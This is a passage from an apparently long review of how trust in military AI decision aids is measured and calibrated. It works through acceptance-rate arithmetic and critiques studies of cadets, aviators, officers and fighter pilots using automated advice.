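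A direct test of personal adaptation would have to separate the timing of help from its amount. Researchers could let one operator's performance control the aid, then give a second operator the aid at the same times, regardless of how the second was doing. If, across many pairs, the first operator in each pair generally did no better than the second, the service could use a simpler schedule. The test should also include an aid that stays on throughout and one that turns on at the same threshold for everyone, because a personal trigger is worth its sensors and upkeep only if it outperforms those cheaper options.

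Until such results exist, it is better for the aid to ask before taking over a task when an operator's performance drops below their personal baseline. For example, it could show Reyes a message that replies are slower than usual and offer to take over route planning. Automatic changes are easier to justify for events that leave no time to ask, such as an incoming missile, and crews can rehearse for those events in advance.

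## Measuring whether trust is calibrated

Explanations and adaptive automation are meant to help operators trust an aid as much as its performance deserves. Testers can check whether they do with three kinds of measure:

- **What operators say.** Operators rate statements such as "I am confident in the system", or estimate how often the aid is right.
- **What operators do.** Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list five behaviours that suit aviation research: following a recommendation, handing the aid a task, taking a task back, leaving the aid alone, and responding quickly or slowly to its prompts.
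- **How either compares with the aid's performance.** The tester sets an operator's estimate of 90% beside the aid's measured 70%, or checks whether the recommendations the operator accepted were right.

That comparison requires measuring trust and reliability in the same unit. For an aid that is right 80% of the time, an operator's estimate of its reliability can be too high or too low, whereas a trust rating of 5 out of 7 cannot.

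Even so, people who misjudge how reliable an aid is can still choose well when to use it. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 16 people searched aerial images. On each of 572 trials, each participant chose between an automated pointer, which appeared at once but was right only 70% of the time, and a commander's pointer, which took five seconds but was always right. The screen showed how old the automated pointer's data were, how many sensors it had, or both, and participants could use this to learn when it would fail. They usually chose the right pointer for the conditions, but on average they overestimated how often the automated one was right. This may be because they mostly used it when it was going to work, and so saw few of its failures.

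### A hundred recommendations

When a task has two possible answers, such as "launcher" and "no launcher", each recommendation can end in four ways:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct answer | Mistake (under-reliance) |
| Advice is wrong | Mistake (over-reliance) | Correct answer |

Suppose Moss and Vega each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right.

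| | Moss | Vega |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All advice accepted | 80% | 76% |
| Correct answers | 64 + 4 = 68 | 72 + 16 = 88 |
| Share of accepted advice that was right | 80% | 95% |
| Share of rejected advice that was wrong | 20% | 67% |

Moss accepts wrong advice as often as right advice, even though Moss's 80% acceptance rate matches the aid's 80% reliability and so looks perfectly calibrated. Out of 100 recommendations, Moss gets 68 correct answers, the same as the average from accepting 80 at random. Accepting all 100 would have given 80 correct answers.

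If r is the aid's reliability, a the share of right advice the operator accepts and w the share of wrong advice the operator accepts, then

share correct = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − w)

For Moss, this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. An operator who cannot tell right advice from wrong accepts both equally often (a = w), and does best by accepting everything whenever the aid is right more than half the time. If that operator instead matches the acceptance rate to the aid's reliability, they make more mistakes. Vega does better by accepting most of the right advice (high a) and little of the wrong advice (low w).

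Blaha and colleagues used the measures in the last two rows of the table, which a commander can use to judge how much weight an operator's decision deserves. But these measures depend on the aid as well as the operator. If the aid became 95% reliable and Vega still accepted 90% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, the share of rejected advice that was wrong would drop from 67% to 30%. a and w are safer for comparing operators who use different aids.

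A percentage for over-reliance is also hard to interpret unless the denominator is given. Vega accepted wrong advice four times, which is 20% of the wrong advice, 5% of the accepted advice and 4% of all the advice.

### Asking for the operator's own answer first

Vega may accept correct advice because it is persuasive or because Vega had already reached the same answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer, saw the advice and then gave a final answer, which lets researchers tell whether the advice changed a participant's answer or already matched it.

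Suppose Vega's own first answers were right in 78 of the 100 cases. The cases where Vega and the aid disagreed might look like this:

| | Cases | What Vega did | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vega wrong, aid right | 20 | Switched to the aid's answer in 12 | Relative AI reliance: 60% |
| Vega right, aid wrong | 18 | Kept the first answer in 16 | Relative self-reliance: 89% |

The aid led Vega to correct 12 wrong answers and abandon two right ones, which raised the number of correct answers from 78 to 88. Of the 72 right recommendations that Vega accepted, 60 only confirmed what Vega already thought. The two rates also suggest different remedies. Vega resists bad advice well but rejects good advice in two out of five cases where it would have corrected a mistake.

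However, asking for a first answer takes time and changes the task. An analyst with a minute per image has time to give one, but a pilot with three seconds to react to a missile warning does not. People may also defend an answer once they have given it, which could make them seem more resistant to the aid than they would be in service.

### What trust questionnaires detect

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation has 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system is dependable", which people rate from 1 to 7. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the questionnaire works for AI. In its first study, 270 people in the United States read a short account of a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher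 among those who read about good performance. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. A version with only three statements predicted these intentions similarly, and would be easier to repeat during a mission.

These are good results for a questionnaire, but nobody in the studies used an AI system. The accounts made clear how well each system had performed, whereas an operator has to work this out from experience. The questionnaire also predicted what people said they would do, which is easier than predicting what they actually do. Soldiers may also give the answers they think their superiors want. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, name this tendency, known as social desirability, as a limitation of such surveys.

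The same 12-statement questionnaire did less well with drone operators who had used an aid. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues wanted a dependable way to raise or lower trust so that later experiments could study how fatigue affects it. They had 22 US Army drone operators search a busy civilian area for an important target during a one-hour simulated mission. An aid also alerted the operators to armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny each alert. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the others.

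Neither this questionnaire nor a second standard one showed a difference in trust between the two groups (p = 0.77 and p = 0.82), but two single questions did. Operators with the better aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. However, *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors*, which used a medical triage scenario, found that a single question and two questionnaires were equally sensitive to changes in trust.

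The experiment was too small to show whether the questionnaires missed a real difference. Wilson and colleagues planned to recruit 34 operators, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. They expected the better aid to raise trust by one standard deviation, and an experiment with 11 people in each group would miss even an effect that large about four times in ten.

They also report that the aid's accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators. But splitting 22 people across two aids and three fatigue levels leaves fewer than four per group on average. The fatigue score bands also overlap at one point and leave a gap at another, so this result is at best a reason for a larger study.

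### Aviators whose trust did not predict their behaviour

Ranes and colleagues compared aviators' trust in automation with their use of it. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours, did four five-minute trials on the Army's Multi-Attribute Task Battery. This test software prompts operators to switch on automation when their performance drops. The aviators could accept a prompt or switch on the automation themselves. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each trial.

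Aviators who tended to trust automation trusted this system more (p = 0.047). But neither trust rating predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted a prompt. The task mattered much more. Out of 68 opportunities per task (17 aviators in four trials), they handed over fuel management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but the radio only 25 times and the warning lights 24 times. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

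As in Jackson and colleagues' collision-avoidance experiment, stated trust was a poor guide to what people did. But *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some studies in which stated trust and behaviour were closely related and others in which they diverged widely.

The aviator study cannot distinguish sensible use of the automation from over-reliance, because it measured how long the automation was on, not whether aviators stepped in when it was wrong. More use was associated with higher scores, about one extra point for every additional 10% of the time the automation was on. But aviators used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have been good enough to be worth using. Five minutes may also have been too short for busy aviators to notice the difference.

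### When reliability changes and trust does not

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, changed an aid's reliability while people were using it. Eighty online participants judged whether a pattern had more blue or more orange squares, with the colors split 51 to 49, then saw the aid's answer and could change their own. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

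Trust stayed about the same in both groups. Reliance, measured as how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from theirs, tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. The two groups' trends differed significantly (p < 0.001), although neither trend was statistically significant on its own. Reliance changed by only about two or three percentage points per block, while the aid's reliability changed by ten.

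Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust, but reliance may have followed the aid's reliability without participants noticing any change in the aid. Suppose a person's first answers are right 70% of the time and the aid's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. When the two disagree, the person is right 70% of the time if the aid is 50% reliable, but never if it is 100% reliable. If people are less sure of their wrong answers, they will switch to the aid's answer more often as it improves, even if their opinion of it never changes. Comparing how often people switched after right and wrong first answers would help test this explanation.

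Participants also had little reason to revise their trust, since they did not learn whether their answers were correct. Many military operators are in the same position. An analyst who confirms a launcher may never hear whether one was there, so if operators keep trusting an aid as its accuracy falls, the reason may be missing information more than poor judgement.

An earlier experiment with a similar design found that trust fell in both groups, even when the aid was improving. Holland and colleagues suspect that the results differ because they asked people for their own answer before showing them the aid's advice. If so, the procedure that best measures reliance may distort the measurement of trust.

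### Rating trust during the mission

A questionnaire at the end of a mission cannot show when trust changed. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a trust rating, from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust), that operators can update with a key press while they work. In the test, 28 participants, five of whom had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators, directed four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The software recommended flight paths, switching between good and poor recommendations every three minutes without warning.

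Trust ratings were related to how people treated the recommendations (p < 0.001). People accepted advice without reading it more often when their trust was high. However, they did so for only 23 of 841 sets of recommendations, because they read about four sets out of five before deciding. The statistical test treated 749 responses as independent, although they came from 28 people, so it overstates how certain the relationship is.

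The rating changed only slightly with the aid's quality. In the first three minutes of a mission, it averaged 2.98 with good recommendations and 2.66 with poor ones. It was not related to how well people did in the mission. Participants also tended to ignore the flashing prompt to update their rating until a researcher reminded them, and nobody would be there to remind them in a real cockpit.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes a later test that put the rating on a tablet in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 novices directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences, using a display that scored how likely each radar signal was to be a real target. The paper reports that the rating again helped to identify trust. Unlike the participants who judged coloured squares, the pilots and novices learned after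 each decision whether they had been right, so they had a fair chance to calibrate their trust. The test also showed that physical measurements of trust can be fragile, as the simulator's metal shell caused heavy data loss from the wristbands meant to record them.

A rating like this is most useful for finding when trust changed. If a pilot's rating drops from 4 to 2 halfway through a mission, testers can check the recording to see whether the aid made a mistake or the pilot misunderstood it.

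### Measures for a military trial

Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers should measure whether people can tell right advice from wrong, which trust ratings and agreement rates do not show. For a target-recognition aid, the core measures would therefore be the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept and the share of right ones that they reject. When the pace allows, testers could take a random sample of cases and ask operators for their own answer before showing them the aid's. This would show the aid's influence without slowing the whole trial.

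Testers should calculate these rates separately for each condition that affects the aid. Suppose an aid is 90% reliable in clear weather and 50% reliable in fog, with equal numbers of cases in each. An operator who estimates its reliability at 70% everywhere is right on average, but trusts it too little in clear weather and too much in fog. Overall acceptance rates can hide the same errors. A trial that reported only overall figures would not show that a crew about to fly into fog trusts the aid too much.

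A short trust rating is still worth collecting because it takes little time and may reveal a problem that the counts do not show. For example, operators who accept good advice but say they distrust the aid may be checking everything twice, which they could not keep up in a busier mission.

All of this requires testers to know the right answer in each case. They can use recorded missions with confirmed outcomes, or add known targets to real images. This is harder with language models, because a paragraph of output may be only partly right. Raees and Papangelis note that most existing measures assume a fixed correct answer, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for generative AI. Testers could break a summary into claims they can check, such as the number of vehicles in a convoy, and record whether the operator accepts each one.

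The measures also need testing with military users. In 20 of the review's 22 studies, the participants were not experts in the task, and many were online workers who classified birds or hotel reviews. Seven studies used simulated AI. The measures are calculated the same way for soldiers, but people who face real consequences may check advice more carefully or have less time to check it.

### What small samples can show about individuals

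Military studies often have about 20 participants, because trained operators are scarce. That can be enough to find large average effects, especially when each person experiences every condition. The study of 17 aviators provided good evidence that people hand over fuel management to automation more readily than radio calls, because it compared each aviator's use of automation across tasks.

Ranes and colleagues' sample of 17 people is far too small to show how operators differ from one another. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between trust and use were 0.30, the study would detect it only about one time in five. The results are therefore compatible with either no link or a moderate one between aviators' trust and their use of automation. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 requires about 85 people.

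Short trials also make the scores imprecise because each is based on only a few wrong recommendations, as is an operator's break-even reliability. Vega accepted 4 of 20 wrong recommendations, but the 95% confidence interval for Vega's true rate runs from about 6% to 44%. Narrowing that to about ten percentage points either side would take roughly 60 wrong recommendations, which means 300 recommendations from an aid that is 80% reliable.

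Noisy scores also make real links with ability harder to detect. Suppose operators accept 20% of wrong advice on average, their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the true correlation with attention control has a magnitude of 0.40. If each operator sees 20 wrong recommendations, the expected observed correlation shrinks to about 0.35. If each sees only five, it shrinks to about 0.27, and detecting it takes more than twice as many people as it would with scores free of noise. A service that wants to know which operators have trouble calibrating their trust would need to pool results across several units, using the same cases and measures in each.

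## What military users do with AI advice

Trials with one or two dozen trained operators cannot show much about how individuals use advice. A short online task is less realistic but can reach many more people. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave one to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. The researchers had reasons to expect the cadets to rely on the software either more or less than the public did. Officers under pressure to act fast might let the software decide, but cadets study military technology and expect to depend on it in combat.

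### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the first five of these ten, they could see enough to check the aircraft against a guide. In the last five, one of the three features was not visible.

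After most answers, a supposed team member gave advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, there was no advice and the first answer stood. The survey software chose at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. The AI was only a line of text on the screen, so the results concern advice labeled as AI, not advice from a real system.

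The public group came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues kept only people who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Both groups averaged about 22 years old. The researchers measured errors using only the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
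| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates are about twice as high as the first percentages because they count only trials with wrong advice. The 3.9% is a share of all 516 trials, whereas the 8.3% is a share of those in which the advice was wrong. About half of the advice was wrong, so the 20 cases of following wrong advice came from about 258 trials, or 7.8%. The same calculation for the public gives 143 in about 796, or 18.0%. The adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background therefore changed the results very little.

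A commander who wants to know how often officers will approve a bad recommendation should use the higher figures, because the lower ones also depend on how often the aid is right.

The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. After the adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 0.39 times the public's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.81.

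### When agreement counts as rejection

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice, and that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. The counts do not support this. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had right advice, 229 rejections would mean that they rejected 89% of it. Because the task had only two answers, cadets could reject right advice only if their first answer was wrong. Their first answers would therefore have been wrong on at least 89% of these trials, yet they got 77% of the practice pictures right.

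This is probably because the study counted a trial as a rejection whenever the participant did not change their answer. Suppose a cadet answers "hostile", the AI gives the same answer, and both are right. The cadet correctly keeps the answer, but the study would record the trial as algorithm aversion. Most of the 229 trials are probably like this. If so, the near-identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1% mean little.

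Subtracting the supposed rejections from the trials with right advice roughly estimates how often the advice corrected a mistake. For cadets this is about 29 trials, compared with 20 in which wrong advice spoiled a right answer. For the public it is about 78, compared with 143. These figures suggest that, on balance, the advice slightly improved the cadets' answers and made the public's worse. The estimates assume that exactly half of the advice was right, and a small departure from half would change the cadets' 29 considerably.

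The survey recorded everyone's first answer, so the researchers could resolve this with their existing data by calculating each group's relative AI reliance, which is how often right advice led people to correct a mistake.

The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after advice of any kind. In the text, cadets switched 6.5% of the time and the public 11.6%. In the tables of summary statistics, the figures are 14% and 23%. In both sets, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public, so the comparison holds, but neither set is reliable by itself.

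### Was it training?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence that training works. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference, although they note that all cadets learn about working with AI and that the academy devoted the 2024–25 year to the theme of humans and machines in war. The experiment did not compare cadets before and after the teaching, or cadets who had it with those who did not.

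Skill at the task is a strong alternative explanation. The public got 52% of the practice pictures right, about what they would get by guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an extensively tested adviser. If that advice turns out to be wrong, they still chose sensibly and did not abandon a sound judgement because a machine disagreed.

The invented figures below show how skill alone could produce a gap of the observed size. In both groups, people who are good at recognising aircraft follow 4% of wrong advice, and people who are poor at it follow 24%.

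| | Good at the task | Poor at the task | Wrong advice followed by the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 80% of the group | 20% of the group | 8% |
| Public | 30% of the group | 70% of the group | 18% |

The groups in this example differ only in how many of their members can do the task, not in how they were trained to use AI.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But the practice scores came from five pictures, which are too few to measure anyone's skill. Chance alone would produce about three quarters of the spread in the public's scores, so adjusting for these scores removes only part of any real difference in skill between the groups.

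General ability could also matter. West Point selects its students, and 59% of the cadets were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36% of the public group. The survey did not test reasoning, working memory or attention control, so it cannot show whether cadets of lower ability were more likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets also attended an American academy, while the public group came from nine countries, and the adjustment did not cover country.

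The three-year gap between the surveys is harder to dismiss than Kahn and colleagues suggest. They argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but how people treat an AI's advice may well have changed between 2022 and 2025, as chatbots came into everyday use. Among the cadets, 14% answered both of the survey's AI quiz questions correctly, compared with only 25 of about 9,000 people in 2022. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater AI background to the spread of AI tools in those years.

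Cadets' general reluctance to change their minds would also explain part of the result. They switched answers less often than the public whether the adviser was a human or an AI, and whether or not it had finished testing. Someone who never changes an answer avoids being misled by wrong advice but also misses the benefit of right advice.

One finding fits the training explanation better than stubbornness. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training, while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). West Point teaches cadets to match their confidence in a system to the evidence that it works, and a description of testing is such evidence. The description did not help them here, because the experiment made the well-tested advisers wrong as often as the others.

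Another possible explanation for this finding is that cadets paid attention to the description because they were good at the task and could be selective about advice. In the larger survey, people who got every practice picture right also treated the two AIs differently, switching their answers after about 20% of the advice from a well-tested AI and 16% from one still in training. People with low practice scores treated both alike.

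Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the study and former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the results suggest training against automation bias could be effective. He added that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A sergeant who has used Maven for a year has more practice with a real aid than most cadets and perhaps less classroom teaching about AI. The results are therefore a poor guide to what that sergeant would do.

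### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) described the larger survey in an earlier paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. Their index of AI background combined a short quiz, how much people had heard or read about AI, and their experience of programming and of using AI products. They estimated how likely people were to change their answer after advice from an AI.

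| | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The figures rise and fall as predicted, but they do not show that the people who know most about AI use advice better, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. If switching 20% of the time is a sign of aversion in people who know nothing about AI, switching 16% of the time should be a sign of stronger aversion in people who know a lot. Calling the experts well calibrated requires evidence that they switched when the advice was right and kept their answers when it was wrong.

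The fall at the top of the index is also uncertain because so few respondents scored in that range. The paper's coefficients put the peak at an index of about 0.42, while three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The coefficients give the final figure of 16% only at an index of 1.0, which no respondent reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary table, they give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background.

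Kahn and colleagues use this curve to argue that cadets started closer to good calibration. The cadets' average index was 0.41, on a slightly different version of the scale. The fitted curve peaks at almost exactly that value, so it predicts that cadets would switch slightly more than the public, but they switched much less. Either the curve does not apply to cadets or something other than AI background made them switch less. In the West Point analysis, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice.

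Horowitz and Kahn's appendix contains better evidence that knowing about AI helps. It covers people who got fewer than 60% of the practice pictures right, and counts only changes from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. About half of these changes were corrections among people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This directly measures whether people took the right advice, and it suggests that AI knowledge benefits those who needed help most. However, people who know a lot about AI may also reason better in general, which the survey did not measure.

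Cadets and the public differed more clearly in their attitudes to AI than in their behaviour. In the West Point study, members of the public who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by seven points. Cadets were more worried that AI is dangerous and also more enthusiastic about its benefits. But a score combining such attitudes did not predict who followed wrong advice, so a unit that changed its members' opinions of AI could not assume it had changed their behaviour.

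### Pilots with one faulty drone

Job experience is different from knowledge of AI. A fighter pilot may know nothing about machine learning but have spent thousands of hours judging whether instruments, weapons and other aircraft are behaving normally. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested whether such pilots can distrust one machine without distrusting the rest.

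In earlier laboratory studies, one unreliable component often lowered people's trust in the reliable ones beside it, which researchers call the pull-down effect. A pilot who stopped using all four drones in a group because one drifted off course would lose the use of three working aircraft.

Thirteen active and retired fighter pilots, with experience in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each, they watched four drones for errors, reported anything odd and chose one drone to strike a ground target. One drone made errors in four scenarios, and all four drones worked perfectly in the other two. This let the researchers compare how much pilots trusted the working drones with and without a faulty one in the group.

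The pilots' trust in the good drones did not fall significantly, but the faulty drone increased their workload. Pilots also reported less workload with drones they trusted more. In some scenarios, the researchers gave the drones different names and capabilities to make them easier to tell apart, but this made no difference. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the drone types.

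These results differ from those of Jackson's two-drone experiment, in which the pull-down effect did appear. Experience could plausibly explain the difference, because pilots are used to flying with wingmen who sometimes perform badly. But the experiments also used different simulators and tasks. A fair test would put novices in the same cockpit as the pilots. It would also have to account for selection, since fighter pilots have passed demanding tests of ability and would probably differ from novices even without their flying hours.

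With 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A simple comparison of two conditions in 13 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. Lyons himself warned against relying on a single study with such a small sample. We can reasonably conclude that experienced pilots do not always distrust a whole group of drones because of one, but not that they are immune to the effect.

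### What senior officers say they would trust

Officers who approve or buy an aid may never use it themselves, but their trust affects whether crews get it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each one. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including what the system did, how precise it was, how much control people kept and how many civilians died.

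Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one mattered:

- **Civilian deaths** had the largest effect. Average trust was about 2.9 with the most deaths, some 1.2 points lower than with the fewest.
- **Precision** raised trust from about 3.4 at the lowest level in the experiment to 3.8 at the highest.
- **Human control** also mattered. Officers gave fully autonomous systems about 3.4 and systems that shared control with people about 3.7.
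- **International rules** on the system's use raised trust by about 0.4 points compared with no rules.

It made no clear difference whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had adopted it.

Like the cadets, who were more willing to follow an adviser that had been tested, the officers responded to a description of how good the system was. However, the descriptions gave officers information that operators seldom have. Someone looking at a yellow box on a screen does not know how precise the system is in that day's weather or how many civilians will die if the box is wrong. The experiment shows which facts officers would want to know, but not whether they would recognise an imprecise system by working with it.

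Officers' stated trust may not determine what they approve, either. Lushenko's (2023) central point in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, an article for a general audience, was that officers can approve AI systems they do not trust. An operator given such a system might assume that senior people trust it, when they approved it for other reasons.

The experiment was not designed to study ability and did not test reasoning or memory. Lushenko found some small differences in trust between ranks, but rank reflects a mixture of age, experience and selection.

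### Expecting a perfect machine

Some people start out believing that machines rarely make mistakes. Psychologists call this a perfect automation schema and usually divide it into high expectations of how well automation will perform and all-or-nothing thinking, which is the belief that a machine that makes a mistake is broken and therefore useless.

The two parts can lead to opposite errors with the same aid. Suppose an aid is 95% reliable, and two sonar operators who would each get 80% of cases right without it both expect it to be perfect. When it wrongly circles a rock, the first operator keeps accepting all of its advice. The second thinks in all-or-nothing terms and switches it off. The first will get about 95% of cases right but catch none of the aid's errors, while the second will drop to 80%. Asking them only how much they trusted the aid at the start would not have revealed this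 difference.

These beliefs are distinct from abilities and broad personality traits, and Brady and colleagues list them separately in their review for the Air Force. The distinction is useful because a commander can correct a false belief about an aid by telling operators how often and when it fails, but cannot improve their working memory with a briefing.

One useful military case is automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes control of a fighter and pulls it up when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has blacked out in a tight turn. Unlike a decision aid, it doesn't wait for anyone to accept its advice. A pilot who expects perfection might lose faith in the system after one needless pull-up during a low attack, even if it would later have saved the aircraft.

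*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) used test pilots' views to identify which qualities of the system could increase trust and so prevent crashes. In a related case study, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues examined how pilot culture and the organisation around the pilots affected that trust. They found that the design suited pilot culture and thought ordinary squadron pilots could come to trust the system appropriately.

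Test pilots are an unusual group to draw that conclusion from. They see a system fail during development, often because it was made to fail, and learn why, so they have less reason than most to think it is perfect or that one error makes it useless. A young pilot who first uses the finished system in a squadron has not had that experience. Neither case study compared pilots with high expectations to pilots with low ones, so the studies are better evidence about what makes a system trustworthy than about which people will trust it too much.

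### Ability and trust after a failure

In Ku's 2024 Clemson University thesis, *The Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Trust Recovery*, participants did a computer task with an automated aid and rated their trust in it before, during and after a period in which the aid failed. Ku also measured their working memory, attention control and fluid intelligence (reasoning ability).

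People with better attention control trusted the aid more before it failed. After the failures, people with higher fluid intelligence regained more trust. Working memory did not predict how much trust people regained, although earlier research had suggested it would matter.

The first result seems to conflict with that of Rovira and colleagues, who found that people with lower working memory trusted automation more. Attention control and working memory tend to be correlated, so one would expect them to affect trust in the same direction. One possible reason for the difference is that Ku's result comes from a period before the aid had failed. It is reasonable to trust an aid that has always been right, and people who watch it closely may notice how well it is doing.

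Better reasoning could help trust recover if it lets people work out that a failure was temporary. For example, ice on a camera might make an aid miss vehicles for ten minutes until the ice melts. An operator who connects the misses with the ice can start using the aid again, while one who saw only unexplained errors may avoid it for the rest of the shift. But if the camera is cracked, renewed trust is a mistake, so more recovery of trust is desirable only when the aid is working again. Ku's finding concerns trust, not whether people then accepted the right advice.

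Ku measured abilities and trust but not how military personnel use advice. Kahn and colleagues measured how future officers use advice, but their only test of ability was five practice pictures. A fairly inexpensive study could combine the two designs. Before new cadets are taught anything about AI, researchers could give them short tests of reasoning, working memory and attention control, a longer set of practice aircraft pictures, and a questionnaire about how perfect they expect machines to be. The cadets would then do the advice task, with their first answers recorded, and repeat it a year later with new pictures.

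If trained cadets followed wrong advice less often than a similar group with equal skill and reasoning scores who had not yet been trained, training would be the likely cause. If the gap between cadets and the public disappeared once the researchers matched people on those scores, the academy would mostly have selected people who were already good at the task. The two results call for different policies, because an army can still train people already in post.

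## Training crews and testing them in exercises

An operator with a good memory and a clear screen may still accept a bad plan if nobody has explained where the aid is weak. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, an AI tool proposed infrared-guided weapons for use in cloudy weather, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, so the weapon might have missed. Selection could supply an operator who keeps the forecast in mind, and design could put the clouds on the same map as the plan. Training can change three other things:

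- **Knowledge of when the aid fails.** The operator learns that this tool tends to overlook the weather.
- **Habits of checking.** The operator looks at the forecast before accepting any plan with an infrared weapon, even on a busy shift.
- **Talk within the crew.** Whoever is watching the weather reports a change before anyone asks, and someone enters it into the tool.

### Thirty crews with a pretend AI pilot

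The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites research in which team training improved performance. Few researchers have studied such training in teams that include an AI agent. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested it with 30 teams of three, who flew a simulated drone and photographed ground targets. In each team, two participants aged 18 to 33 worked as navigator and photographer. The pilot was a researcher in another room who followed a script, but the participants believed the pilot was a computer program.

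This human-machine crew was a team in the strict sense because no member could photograph a target alone. The navigator told the pilot the target and the speed limits for the route. The pilot and photographer then agreed on an altitude and airspeed that suited the camera, and the photographer told the others whether the picture was good.

Every team had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, in one of three versions. Ten teams received each version:

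- **Coordination training** encouraged participants to share essential information. In the practice mission, the pilot set an example by sending information early and asking for anything missing after 20 seconds instead of 60.
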